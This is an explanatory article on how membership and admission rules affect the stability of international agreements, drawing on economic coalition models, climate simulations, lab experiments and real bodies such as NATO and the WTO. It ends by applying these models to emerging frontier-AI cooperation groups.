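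As the number of countries grows, attracting members becomes harder relative to persuading a club to accept them. To hold everyone in, the private benefit has to be worth 4 to each country when there are five countries and 31.5 when there are ten. The loss that members will accept to admit a newcomer grows more slowly. When a lone country joins, three members accept a fall of up to 2.5 each in their private benefit, and nine accept a fall of up to 8.5. A private benefit that could hold four countries together would therefore do little to hold ten together.

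### Linking agreements and penalizing outsiders

Economists have studied such combinations as issue linkage, the negotiation of two issues as a single agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco proposed linking environmental cooperation to joint research, and Barrett proposed linking it to trade. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* reports that exclusive benefits for members have enlarged climate coalitions in this literature. It also describes Cabon-Dhersin and Ramani's proposal that membership gives a country extra gains by bringing it into a social network.

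Countries might nevertheless decide not to link the issues. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, model this decision as a game with three stages:

1. Countries vote on whether to combine an environmental agreement with one on technology. Linkage requires unanimity.
2. They choose which of the available agreements to sign. Anyone may join.
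3. They set their policies.

Linking the two agreements can increase membership of the environmental agreement, which provides a public good, but reduce membership of the technology agreement. Carraro and Marchiori prove that when linkage enlarges the environmental agreement, the combined agreement never has more members than the technology agreement would have alone. Above the size at which the environmental agreement is stable on its own, members would rather free-ride on the environment. Only the technology benefit keeps them in, so membership cannot grow past the point where that benefit is no longer enough to make them stay.

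Voting can also block a linkage that would raise total payoffs. Suppose the private benefit in the four-country example is worth 3 at every club size. With separate agreements, all four countries share technology but only three cut emissions jointly. The country outside the environmental treaty gets 9.5 + 3 = 12.5. If the agreements are linked, all four join and get 11 each. Carraro and Marchiori assume that a country votes for linkage only if the worst it could get with linkage exceeds the best it could get without it. Since 11 is less than 12.5, the vote fails.

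This is a very cautious way to vote. A country with an equal chance of each role under separate agreements would expect 9.5, so it would accept a certain 11. With five countries and a private benefit of 5, linkage passes even this strict test, because each country gets 17.5 with linkage and at most 15.5 without. Carraro and Marchiori also find that majority voting makes linkage easier to adopt, and that linkage is more likely when outsiders receive little of the technology benefit.

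Carraro and Marchiori's model assumes that a member's benefit from joint research first rises with the number of members and then falls. Cooperation lowers members' costs and lets them take market share from outsiders, but the gain in market share disappears once there are no outsiders left. The same kind of advantage over outsiders leads members of Yi's joint ventures to refuse newcomers. Carraro and Marchiori assume open membership, so members cannot refuse anyone, but they note that other membership rules could give different results.

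If members can refuse entry, linkage can also make them more willing to let others in. Suppose v(3) is 6 and v(4) is 4. A club that only shared technology would turn the fourth country away, because each member would lose 2. If the club also cuts emissions, the fourth country's entry gives each member a public benefit of 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. The members then have a reason to accept the outsider, which wants to join for the private benefit.

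A club can instead penalize countries that stay out. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that members commit to a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. Any country could avoid the tariff by joining on the same terms. In his model, cooperation largely fails without penalties, but small trade penalties can support a large, stable coalition that cuts emissions substantially.

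In the four-country example, a penalty of 1.5 on an outsider would be enough to hold {4} together, the same amount as the private benefit required. But a penalty gives members less reason to exclude anyone than a private benefit does, because they have no shrinking benefit to protect. Admitting the fourth country would still bring each member 2.5, so they would refuse it only if each earned more than that from penalizing it. If the penalty of 1.5 were transferred to the three members, each would receive 0.5.

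## Tests with calibrated climate models and laboratory groups

Most of the results so far assume identical countries, but real countries differ in how much damage they expect from climate change and in how much it costs them to cut emissions. Coalition games with such differences can rarely be solved with algebra, so economists estimate costs and benefits for each region of the world, calculate what the regions would get under each coalition structure, and test by computer which structures are stable. They can then rank the membership rules with realistic payoffs, but they can't tell from these calculations whether governments would choose as the models assume. A few laboratory experiments have studied how people choose under different rules for forming groups.

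### Twelve regions over a hundred years

Finus and colleagues divided the world into twelve regions and calculated the effects of cutting carbon emissions over the century from 2010. Twelve regions can form more than four million coalition structures. As in the four-country example, benefits rise in proportion to total global cuts, so a region that stays alone cuts the same amount whatever the others do.

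In the model, avoiding a ton of carbon brings $77 in benefits worldwide. The European Union gets about $18 of this, the United States $17, Japan $13 and China less than $5. China, the United States and India are among the cheapest places to cut emissions, and Brazil and Japan are the most expensive.

A coalition cuts emissions until the last ton costs as much to cut as it is worth to all the members together. China alone would stop when the cost reached about $5 a ton. In a coalition with the EU, it would continue until the cost reached $23, but each ton cut would still be worth less than $5 to China itself, so China has little reason to join without compensation.

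The EU would like to join coalitions that include China. Suppose China has formed a pair with the energy-exporting countries, a region that includes the Middle East, Mexico and Indonesia. The pair cuts emissions until further cuts would cost more than $7 a ton. If the EU joined, all three would cut up to $25 a ton, and most of the extra cuts would take place in China. The EU would gain and China would lose. Under open membership, China cannot keep the EU out and can only respond by leaving. If admission requires unanimity, China can refuse, and the pair is stable.

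When countries differ, the right to refuse can therefore matter even with a single treaty, which it never did in the pollution example.

Finus and colleagues tested each membership rule with five ways of sharing the gains. The first has no transfers. In the other four, each member receives what it would have had without any cooperation, plus a share of the coalition's gain. These shares are equal, proportional to population, proportional to gross domestic product (GDP), or inversely proportional to GDP per person, which economists call "ability to pay".

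Total net benefits over the century are $6,460 billion if every region acts alone and $18,838 billion under full cooperation. The table shows how much of this gap the best stable structure closes.

| Sharing of gains | Open membership, one agreement | Open membership, several agreements | Unanimous admission, one agreement | Unanimous admission, several agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | No stable coalition | No stable coalition | 6% | 15% |
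| By GDP | 24% | No stable coalition | 24% | 33% |
| By population | 6% | No stable coalition | 6% | 21% |
| Equal shares | 13% | No stable coalition | 13% | No stable coalition |
| By ability to pay | 9% | No stable coalition | 9% | No stable coalition |

Without transfers, no coalition is stable under open membership. The best structure under unanimous admission has four separate coalitions, and total net benefits reach $8,299 billion:

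- Japan and the EU
- China and the energy exporters
- the former Soviet Union and the "rest of the world" region
- India, Brazil and a group of other rich countries, including Canada and Australia

The United States, Eastern Europe and a group of fast-growing Asian economies stay alone. Without transfers, the United States belongs to no stable coalition under any of the rules.

GDP-based transfers close more of the gap than the right to refuse does. With these transfers, a single open agreement between the EU and China is stable and closes 24 percent of the gap, compared with 15 percent for the four coalitions without transfers. The EU receives about 90 percent of the pair's gain and China about 10 percent, which is enough for China to prefer the agreement to acting alone. The number of members is a poor guide to what an agreement achieves, since these two regions close more of the gap than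 nine regions in four coalitions.

When there is only one agreement and members share the gains, the right to refuse new members does not improve the best outcome. Raising the total from 24 to 33 percent requires both several agreements and the right to refuse. The best structure pairs the EU with China, and Japan with Eastern Europe. The United States joins Brazil and the fast-growing Asian economies, and the other rich countries join the energy exporters. If any region could join any of these coalitions, at least one would gain by moving.

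Majority admission gives the same best results as unanimity under all four transfer schemes. Without transfers it does worse. The only stable coalition then consists of the former Soviet Union, Brazil and the rest of the world, and it closes 4 percent of the gap.

In this model, giving poorer regions a larger share of the coalition's gain keeps rich regions out, though it may seem fairer. Under the ability-to-pay scheme, China and India form a stable pair. If the EU joined them, it would receive only about 1 percent of the coalition's gain, so it does better outside, where it benefits from their emission cuts without paying for them.

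In the simulations, the right to refuse adds both better and worse stable structures. With GDP-based transfers and several agreements, it makes seven more structures stable, all better than the EU–China pair. Under the ability-to-pay scheme, it adds three, each a pair of rich regions, and all are worse than the China–India pair.

Full cooperation is never stable. A coalition of the industrialized regions that originally accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol is never stable either. It would close 28 percent of the gap, or 18 percent without the United States. The best stable structure leaves global emissions only 12.6 percent below their projected level, compared with 7.4 percent under no cooperation and 31.9 percent under full cooperation.

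Earlier calculations with the same model, reported in Finus's 2008 review, strengthen the case for transfers. They use a lower estimate of climate damage and assume a single open agreement. If members share the gain in proportion to their emissions, the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters form a stable coalition that closes about 36 percent of the gap. This is more than any structure in the table achieves, and it requires no separate agreements or right to refuse members. A well-chosen transfer scheme can therefore achieve at least as much as a change in the membership rule. Finus and colleagues did not test emissions-based shares with exclusive membership, so combining them might achieve more.

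### Six regions over 350 years

*New Roads to International Environmental Agreements* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2003) reports a similar test with a more detailed model of the economy and the climate. The model covers the years 1990 to 2330 and has six regions, which can form 203 coalition structures. Regions choose how much to invest and how much to cut emissions, and outsiders may emit more when a coalition cuts back. The transfer scheme gives larger shares of the gain to regions that expect more damage.

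The open-membership game differs from the version with several agreements described earlier only in that a region that is alone may decline a partner. Majority admission requires more than half of the members to agree, so either member of a pair can keep a newcomer out.

The table again shows the share of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation that the best stable structure closes.

| Transfers and number of agreements | Open membership | Majority admission | Unanimous admission |
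|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers, one agreement | No stable coalition | 57% | 61% |
| No transfers, several agreements | No stable coalition | 58% | 61% |
| Transfers, one agreement | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Transfers, several agreements | 68% | 74% | 74% |

The two models share several results. Without transfers, open membership produces no stable coalition. Full cooperation is never stable. With transfers and a single agreement, the right to refuse makes no difference to the best outcome. The best outcome overall comes from combining transfers, several agreements and exclusive membership.

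Transfers do not always help. With one agreement and unanimous admission, the best outcome falls from 61 to 57 percent when members use transfers to share the gain. A coalition of the United States, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world is stable without transfers but not under this scheme.

Coalitions close much more of the gap in this six-player model than in the twelve-region model, partly because the players are larger. One player is the "rest of the world", which acts as a single government and had 59 percent of the world's population in 1990, so any pair that includes it covers most of the world's people.

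Another assumption probably exaggerates what coalitions achieve. Eyckmans and Finus reduced the damage that the rest of the world takes into account when it acts alone, because it consists of many countries that would free-ride on each other. They used the full damage when it joins a coalition, so joining appears to end the free-riding among those countries too. Every stable coalition structure in their results has the rest of the world in a coalition, so the assumption affects all the percentages in the table.

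The gains from cooperation are also small. Full cooperation raises the present value of world consumption by only about half of one percent, because abatement is costly in the model and most of its benefits come in the distant future.

### How far the rankings can be trusted

*The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes* (Finus, Altamirano-Cabrera and van Ierland, 2005) also found that exclusive membership does better than open membership, and unanimity better than majority voting. This is weak confirmation, because the paper uses the same twelve-region model as Finus and colleagues. The six-region model is a better check, although Finus worked on that too.

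The twelve-region model uses old data, taking its abatement costs from a 1998 study and its regional damages from work published in 1995 and 1997. Finus and colleagues did update the worldwide benefit of avoiding a ton of carbon, from $37 to $77, using a 2005 survey of estimates. The update tripled the gain from full cooperation but hardly changed which coalitions were stable. The ranking therefore does not depend much on the overall severity of climate change.

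Which regions form a stable coalition may depend on how they compare with one another. The EU and China form a stable pair because China's emission cuts are cheap and its expected climate damage is low. Finus and colleagues expected both to change as China grew richer, making its interests more like those of industrialized countries. They thought such changes would alter the membership of stable coalitions but not their main conclusions. The simulations are therefore better evidence about membership rules than about which countries should form an agreement.

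The results in the tables also depend on the model's assumptions about governments. In the model, each government knows everyone's costs and benefits, cares only about the climate, and keeps its promises. Coalitions choose whatever maximizes their members' total payoff. Finus and colleagues doubt this last assumption because governments often agree on smaller cuts and do not make them where they are cheapest. They cite simulations in which less ambitious agreements attract more members and achieve more overall. If so, the coalitions in the tables may be small partly because the model requires so much of each member.

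When several structures are stable, the model does not predict which one will form. The percentages in the tables are for the best stable structure under each rule. With GDP-based transfers, several agreements and the right to refuse, the best stable structure closes 33 percent of the gap and the worst closes 25 percent.

### Restricting entry in laboratory groups

In a standard public goods experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Contributions benefit the whole group, but each person earns more by keeping the money. Most such experiments assign people to fixed groups, but in a 1999 experiment Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser let participants change groups freely. Cooperative people kept moving to get away from free-riders, who followed them. Contributions averaged 52 percent.

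Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation*, varied the rules themselves. They compared three:

- free entry and free exit
- restricted entry with free exit
- free entry with restricted exit

The first rule corresponds to open membership, the second resembles exclusive membership, and the third resembles a rule that members need consent to leave. Ahn and colleagues found that the rules significantly affected how individuals behaved.

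*Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009) reports a second series of experiments, which used the same kinds of rules with a good that becomes crowded, so that each member gets less from it once the group is too large. Some participants earned more on average under restricted entry than under either of the other rules, and groups with restricted entry came closer to the best size. This agrees with the earlier club example, in which members turn a newcomer away because admitting one would reduce each member's private benefit.

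In groups of the same size, people also contributed more when entry was restricted. This cannot happen in the two-stage game, where members always choose the contributions that maximize their joint payoff, whatever the entry rule. The laboratory participants instead decided individually how much to give.

One likely reason is that people give more when they expect their partners to do the same. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, surveyed 62 papers and found that cooperators react strongly to free-riders, regardless of how the groups were formed. Members who control entry can try to keep free-riders out. In the models, every country that joins contributes, so members refuse entry for other reasons, either to stop a country from leaving one coalition for another or to keep out a country whose membership would be costly. The models may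 therefore underestimate the value of choosing members carefully.

These results apply more directly to clubs than to climate treaties, because in the 2009 experiments a group that rejected a free-rider also denied that person its benefits. Even in clubs, restricting entry may not benefit everyone, since only some participants earned more.

### Inviting members one at a time

In *Invitation Games*, Abe, Funaki and Shinoda (2021) studied the order in which people decide whether to join a coalition. Existing members could not refuse anyone, so the experiment tests the timing of decisions, not members' consent. Ninety students at Waseda University in Tokyo played ten games in changing groups of three. Each student had a list of coalitions they wanted to belong to, and everyone could see all three lists. Students earned 30 points for joining if the resulting coalition was on their list and nothing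 if it was not. They always earned 15 for declining.

Each student played every game in two ways. In one, all three players decided at the same time. In the other, they decided in turn and could see the earlier choices. Abe and colleagues measured efficiency as the points a group earned divided by the most it could have earned. Deciding in turn was more efficient in all ten games, by 4 to 52 percentage points, and by 18 on average.

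One game shows a simple reason for this. All three students wanted only the coalition of all three. When they decided at the same time, each risked getting nothing if someone else declined. Deciding in turn let the second and third students see whether the coalition was still possible, and efficiency was 23 percentage points higher.

This seems to conflict with Finus and Rundshagen's conclusion that countries may do better to decide together. The difference comes from outsiders' payoffs. In the pollution example, a country can gain by committing early to stay out. A student who declined got 15 points whatever the others did, so had nothing to gain from such a commitment. Inviting members in turn should therefore work best when outsiders get no share of the coalition's benefits.

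The students often failed to think far enough ahead. In one game, the first student could have earned 30 points by joining. The second student would then have done best to decline, because if the second joined, the third would join too and leave the second with nothing. The first student had to anticipate both later decisions to see this. Only 8 of the 30 students in that position joined. In another game, 35 percent of the first students joined when they should have declined. Students who decided last had no later choices to predict and made few mistakes.

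In Bloch's sequential game, players must reason much further ahead when many countries take part. Governments have more time and better advice than students in an hour-long experiment, but they know less about one another's interests. Abe and colleagues expect deciding in turn to work less well when players do not know the preferences of those who choose after them.

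## How existing international bodies admit members

In most of the models so far, members know what an applicant will contribute and judge it only on that. Governments in real organizations often know less about an applicant and care about more than its contribution. Political scientists have studied existing bodies' records to learn why some governments keep others out.

### Screening out cheats

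Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat membership rules as something states design to solve problems between them. They expected states to restrict membership more when members have stronger incentives to cheat. Cheating is harder to control in a large group, and if members can withhold the benefits from outsiders, other states have a reason to accept the conditions for joining. They also expected tighter membership when states are unsure of one another's intentions, and wider membership when states disagree about how to divide the gains.

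When members are unsure of an applicant's intentions, a demanding entry requirement can separate states that value the organization's goals from those that plan to break its rules, because the second group will find the requirement too burdensome. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) makes applicants bring key economic laws into line with its rules, and NATO expects political and military reforms before it admits a country.

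Eight case studies tested these ideas. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reports that three of them examined the prediction about cheating and all three contradicted it, two with qualifications. States rarely expel one another, so expulsion is not much of a threat to a member that cheats. Excluding a country can also defeat the purpose of an agreement. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany is useless to the Dutch.

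The other two predictions did better, each with clear support in two studies. But the contributors concentrated on the predictions most relevant to their own cases, so a few favourable findings are weak evidence.

### Starting with a few committed states

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that organizations that start small tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start with many members. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) explains the argument with eleven states voting on a single pollution limit for all members. Suppose their preferred limits run from 1 for the keenest state to 11 for the most reluctant. If all eleven join at once and decide by majority, the limit is 6, the preference of the state in the middle. If the five keenest states start alone, the limit is 3,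 and they can admit others as they become willing to accept a low limit.

Starting with few members can have a lasting effect even if the newcomers' preferences never change. Downs and his co-authors assume that decisions need a two-thirds majority. With the limit at 3, the five founders could admit the next three states without the limit changing, because only five of the eight members would vote to raise it and six votes are needed. A ninth member would provide the sixth vote. If the same eight states had founded the organization together, the group's median would have been between 4 and 5.

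Gilligan objects that admitting a reluctant state weakens an agreement only if every member must have the same limit. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes whom to invite and sets a separate policy for each, and the agreement takes effect only if every invited state accepts. Admitting a reluctant state then does not require the others to do less, and they may even do more. The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols both allowed different countries different levels of emissions.

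The eleven-state example has another weakness. A common limit of 3 lets the two keenest states pollute more than they want to. If each state would emit its preferred amount without a treaty, and members emit exactly what the limit allows, total pollution is 66 with no treaty, with the club of five or with all eleven as members, so the small club's stricter limit does not help the environment.

Trade provides some evidence for starting small. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* reports that the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), were most effective when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. But later members also differed from the founders, so the decline could reflect who joined as well as how many. GATT's membership was also fairly broad from the start. Its 23 founders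 made up about 60 percent of the market economies of 1947, and Gilligan notes that some early members, such as India, were among the most protectionist countries in the world.

### Admitting friends and excluding rivals

In the 2023 book *Discriminatory Clubs*, Christina Davis argued that governments often choose partners for reasons unrelated to an organization's official task. As Davis (2025) summarizes the argument in *Who Joins the Club?*, founders deliberately write vague entry rules that let them admit allies quickly on easy terms and demand more from rivals. In an interview with Genieser in *Members Only*, Davis recalls a Korean official describing how Korea first approached the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, in the 1980s. Members politely replied that the OECD was an exclusive club, without saying why Korea did not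 qualify. Korea joined in 1996, after it had become a democracy and the Cold War had ended.

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, tested whether political alignment affects membership in 231 economic organizations between 1949 and 2014. They left out organizations that accept any country, and measured alignment by alliances and by how similarly countries voted at the United Nations. Countries aligned with an organization's members were more likely to belong to it, even after Davis and Pratt controlled for trade with those members. They estimated that alignment explained 44 percent of membership decisions.

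A club that chooses members this way can turn away a useful contributor and admit a weak one. For example, Turkey joined the OECD in 1961 although it could add little to economic coordination.

The statistics leave the motive uncertain. Stone (2023), in a review of *Discriminatory Clubs*, points out that alliances and similar voting records may reflect shared ideology or culture as well as security interests. For most organizations, the data record who joined but not who applied, so rivals may be absent because members rejected them or because they never wanted to join. The WTO is an exception because it records both applications and entries, and alignment predicts both. But a rival that expects to be rejected may not apply.

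Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, asks why members would not sometimes admit rivals instead, to restrain them. Supporters of China's entry into the WTO in 2001 hoped that membership would bring it under the trading system's rules and prevent conflict with the West. Opponents feared that it would strengthen a competitor. Carnegie suggests that Davis's pattern may hold mainly for Western organizations, because some researchers think China uses its own organizations to court countries with which it has weak ties.

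### Five accession rules compared

Under Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members may invite another European state to join only by unanimous agreement. Each member must then ratify the newcomer's entry, so each has a second chance to block it. Under Article 49 of the European Union's consolidated treaty (European Union, 2016), any European state that respects the Union's values may apply. Admission requires a unanimous decision by the member governments and the consent of the European Parliament, and every member state must also ratify the terms of entry.

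The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, admits countries by consensus, so a single objection can keep an applicant out. Under the WTO's written rules, any government that controls its own trade policy may apply, and two thirds of the members can approve the terms. In practice, members seek consensus, and negotiations can stall as long as an important member objects.

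The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has open membership. Under a form of minimum participation clause, it could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. According to Gilligan, 29 states and the European Community, with 82 percent of consumption, were members when it took effect in 1989. Members also had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members that did not meet the treaty's limits. Like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, this ban gave outsiders a reason to join.

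| Body | Who can refuse an applicant | What happens when a member leaves | Can members withhold the benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Any member | It goes alone, after a year's notice | Mostly, since the defence guarantee covers only members |
| European Union | Any member government, or the European Parliament | It goes alone, usually within two years | Mostly, since members control market access and voting rights |
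| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Any member | It stops taking part, as the guidelines are not a treaty | Partly, since outsiders also gain from limits on nuclear weapons |
| World Trade Organization | More than a third of members on paper, any influential member in practice | It goes alone, after six months' notice | Mostly, since members need not offer outsiders the same tariffs |
| Montreal Protocol | Nobody | It goes alone, after a year's notice, and faces the trade limits | No for the ozone layer, yes for trade in the chemicals |

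None of the five bodies dissolves when a member leaves. When the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, the other 27 countries stayed together, as the models with continuation after exit assume. Members also cannot veto a departure. EUR-Lex's *Withdrawal from the European Union* describes withdrawal as voluntary and unilateral. The two sides are supposed to negotiate terms, but under Article 50 of the European Union treaty, a country's membership ends two years after it gives notice even if there is no deal, unless it and all the other members agree to extend the talks. The unanimity rules in the table therefore control only entry. Members stay because they would lose something by leaving, such as a defence guarantee or access to a market.

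An organization's success does not prove the value of its admission rule, because governments choose rules to suit the problem, and the problem also affects the result. The Montreal Protocol is open to all countries, and every country in the United Nations has joined. But a fairly small group of countries consumed most of the chemicals it controls, so an agreement among them could achieve a great deal whatever rule it used for the rest. The Kyoto Protocol was open too, and most countries never accepted limits under it. NATO admits members unanimously, but its founders already shared an enemy. To isolate the effect of a rule, researchers would need organizations that face the same problem under different rules, or one that changed its rule for unrelated reasons.

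Davis and Pratt raise a similar difficulty for research on peace. Countries that belong to the same organizations may fight less because of their membership, or because they were already on good terms when they joined.

### The price of a single veto

Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By October, 28 of the 30 members had ratified its entry. Turkey held out, complaining that Sweden sheltered Kurdish militants and restricted arms sales to Turkey. Sweden lifted the restrictions and tightened its terrorism laws. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's entry in January 2024, and within days the US government cleared a sale of F-16 fighter jets that Turkey had sought since 2021. Hungary ratified last, in February, just after Sweden agreed to sell it four fighter jets. Sweden joined in March, almost 22 months after applying. Until then, it had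 no claim to NATO's defence guarantee.

The timing suggests that both governments used their votes to obtain other things they wanted, which economists call hold-up, but it does not prove that they would otherwise have refused admission. The basic models leave out hold-up because their members have no other dealings with one another and vote based only on how the newcomer would affect their payoffs from the coalition.

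The four-country example shows how much a single vote can be worth. In the club where each member receives a private benefit of 3, each of the three existing members gains 2.5 if the fourth country joins, and the newcomer gains 1.5, so in the basic model everyone votes yes. But under unanimous admission, one member can threaten to refuse. A refusal would deprive the other two members and the newcomer of a combined 6.5, so they would be better off paying that member anything up to that amount for its vote. The threat isn't empty, although the member would lose its own gain of 2.5 by carrying it out.

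Entry can fail if two members demand payment for their consent at the same time. If each demands 3, the third member and the newcomer would have to pay 6 but would gain only 4 between them. Under majority admission, no single member could extract a payment, because the other two could admit the newcomer without its consent. By the same logic, a majority rule would have let Sweden into NATO in 2022.

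Majority admission has its own drawback in an alliance, where members promise to help defend each other. An outvoted government would have to promise to help defend a country whose admission it had opposed. The case for a veto is weaker where a newcomer imposes few obligations on existing members.

Powerful countries also use their ability to block applicants as leverage. Davis and Pratt report that the United States has used its veto over Iran's entry into the WTO as a bargaining chip in talks about Iran's nuclear program, an issue unrelated to the WTO's written conditions. This leverage shrinks sharply once the applicant joins, so a member that wants a concession has reason to delay an applicant it would eventually accept.

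India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group has stalled for much longer than Sweden's did. Governments created the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 the group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India applied for membership in 2016. China has led the opposition, arguing that members should first agree on how to treat applicants that have not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India was still seeking entry to the 48-member group in mid-2026, when Slovakia restated its support, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

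The delay has hurt India less than exclusion usually would, because the exemption already lets it buy nuclear fuel and reactors from members, but it has no vote on the group's rules. Caution is one plausible explanation for China's objection, since Koremenos and colleagues regard a refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a strong signal about a state's intentions. Under Davis's theory, the objection would instead reflect China's rivalry with India and its friendship with Pakistan, which applied for membership days after India did.

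The order of entry also matters under consensus. If India joined first, it could block Pakistan indefinitely, so a member that favours Pakistan has reason to insist on admitting both or neither. The models leave out this effect because they treat each application separately. Every country admitted under a unanimity rule gains a veto over later applicants, and often over the body's other decisions. The WTO had grown to 164 members by 2023, and Stone, summarizing Davis, links this expansion to the deadlock in the Doha round of trade talks. Governments responded by negotiating more trade deals in smaller groups.

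## What the models imply for invitation-only frontier AI clubs

Governments and companies have also begun to cooperate in small groups on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time. Economists built the coalition models above for pollution, research, cartels and trade, so applying them to AI is an inference. How well they apply depends on what an AI club does and whom it leaves out.

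### How current groupings admit members

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint declaration of November 2026, comes closest to open membership. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and states that the call "remains open to new endorsements". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with a list from a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but drops the company Sakana AI. The call sets no conditions for endorsers and gives nobody the right to refuse one. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

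The signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations and to create a public repository, so outsiders benefit too. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. The signatories also commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but haven't decided whether they need a new mechanism to do so. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak.

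The Paris signatories want the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) to make test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They do not explain in their declaration how a country joins the network. China was not among the network's ten founding members in 2024.

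The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a club of companies. President Trump signed it in September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the controls, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. They will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino mentions no procedure for admitting other companies. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the companies set themselves a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors.

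Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, offers its members more tangible benefits. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the founding declaration, which has no accession clause. The signatories say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology and protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", but they define neither term.

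Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, expected it to reach 22 signatories in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). In November, ten participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

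| Grouping | Who may join | What members share or promise | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | New endorsers, with no stated conditions | Test results, incident information, shutdown mechanisms | The published test results |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Not stated in the Paris Call | Methods for testing models | Methods and results, where members publish them |
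| White House Accord | Not stated in Mascellino's account | Internal controls, audits, meetings on standards | Safer models, if the controls work |
| Pax Silica | No accession clause, though the text refers to "trusted partners" | Access to technology, investment, secure supply chains | Less access, if members distrust them |

None of these groups has announced an agreement to train models more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

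### Proposals for a club or treaty

Published proposals go further than the current groupings, and they differ in who would start the club. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies start it. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with one another and use their control over advanced chips to stop non-members from undercutting them. Outsiders would also gain from the members' restraint, but members could withhold the shared benefits from them.

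Robert Trager and colleagues suggest something closer to open entry in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would certify countries whose regulation of AI met its standards. Other countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them specialized chips. A country would get in by meeting the standards and would not need every member's approval.

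In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would include the main rivals from the beginning. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. Because the two governments distrust each other, the coalition would check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them.

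### The argument for choosing members

The coalition models support an invitation-only club if five things are true:

1. Outsiders gain when members hold back.
2. The club stays small because members leave or because free entry unsettles it, and not because too few want to join.
3. The club can do its job without those it leaves out.
4. Members will refuse applicants, or dissolve the club, when they have said they would.
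5. Members judge applicants by what they would add to safety, and not by commercial or military advantage.

If some of these assumptions are false, a club can't rely on the finding that exclusive membership makes agreements more stable. It may still have good reasons to be selective, such as protecting secrets.

### Whether outsiders gain

Outsiders would gain from a slowdown by members. If members train new models more carefully and so reduce the risk of an accident that would harm everyone, outsiders are safer too, without having to slow down themselves. They also get a chance to overtake the members, an advantage that outsiders in the pollution example don't have.

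The four-country example can include this rivalry. Suppose that when one country holds back more than another, each unit of difference shifts a third of a unit of payoff from the first to the second. A lone country then doesn't hold back at all, and each member of a trio holds back by 2.67 units instead of 3. In {3,1}, the outsider gets 10.67 and each member gets 3.56. In {4}, each country still gets 8 because all four hold back equally.

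With rivalry, a country gains 2.67 by leaving {4}, up from 1.5, but each member of the trio would also gain 4.44 if the fourth country joined, up from 2.5. A slowdown club therefore has a worse free-rider problem than a climate treaty and even less reason to exclude anyone.

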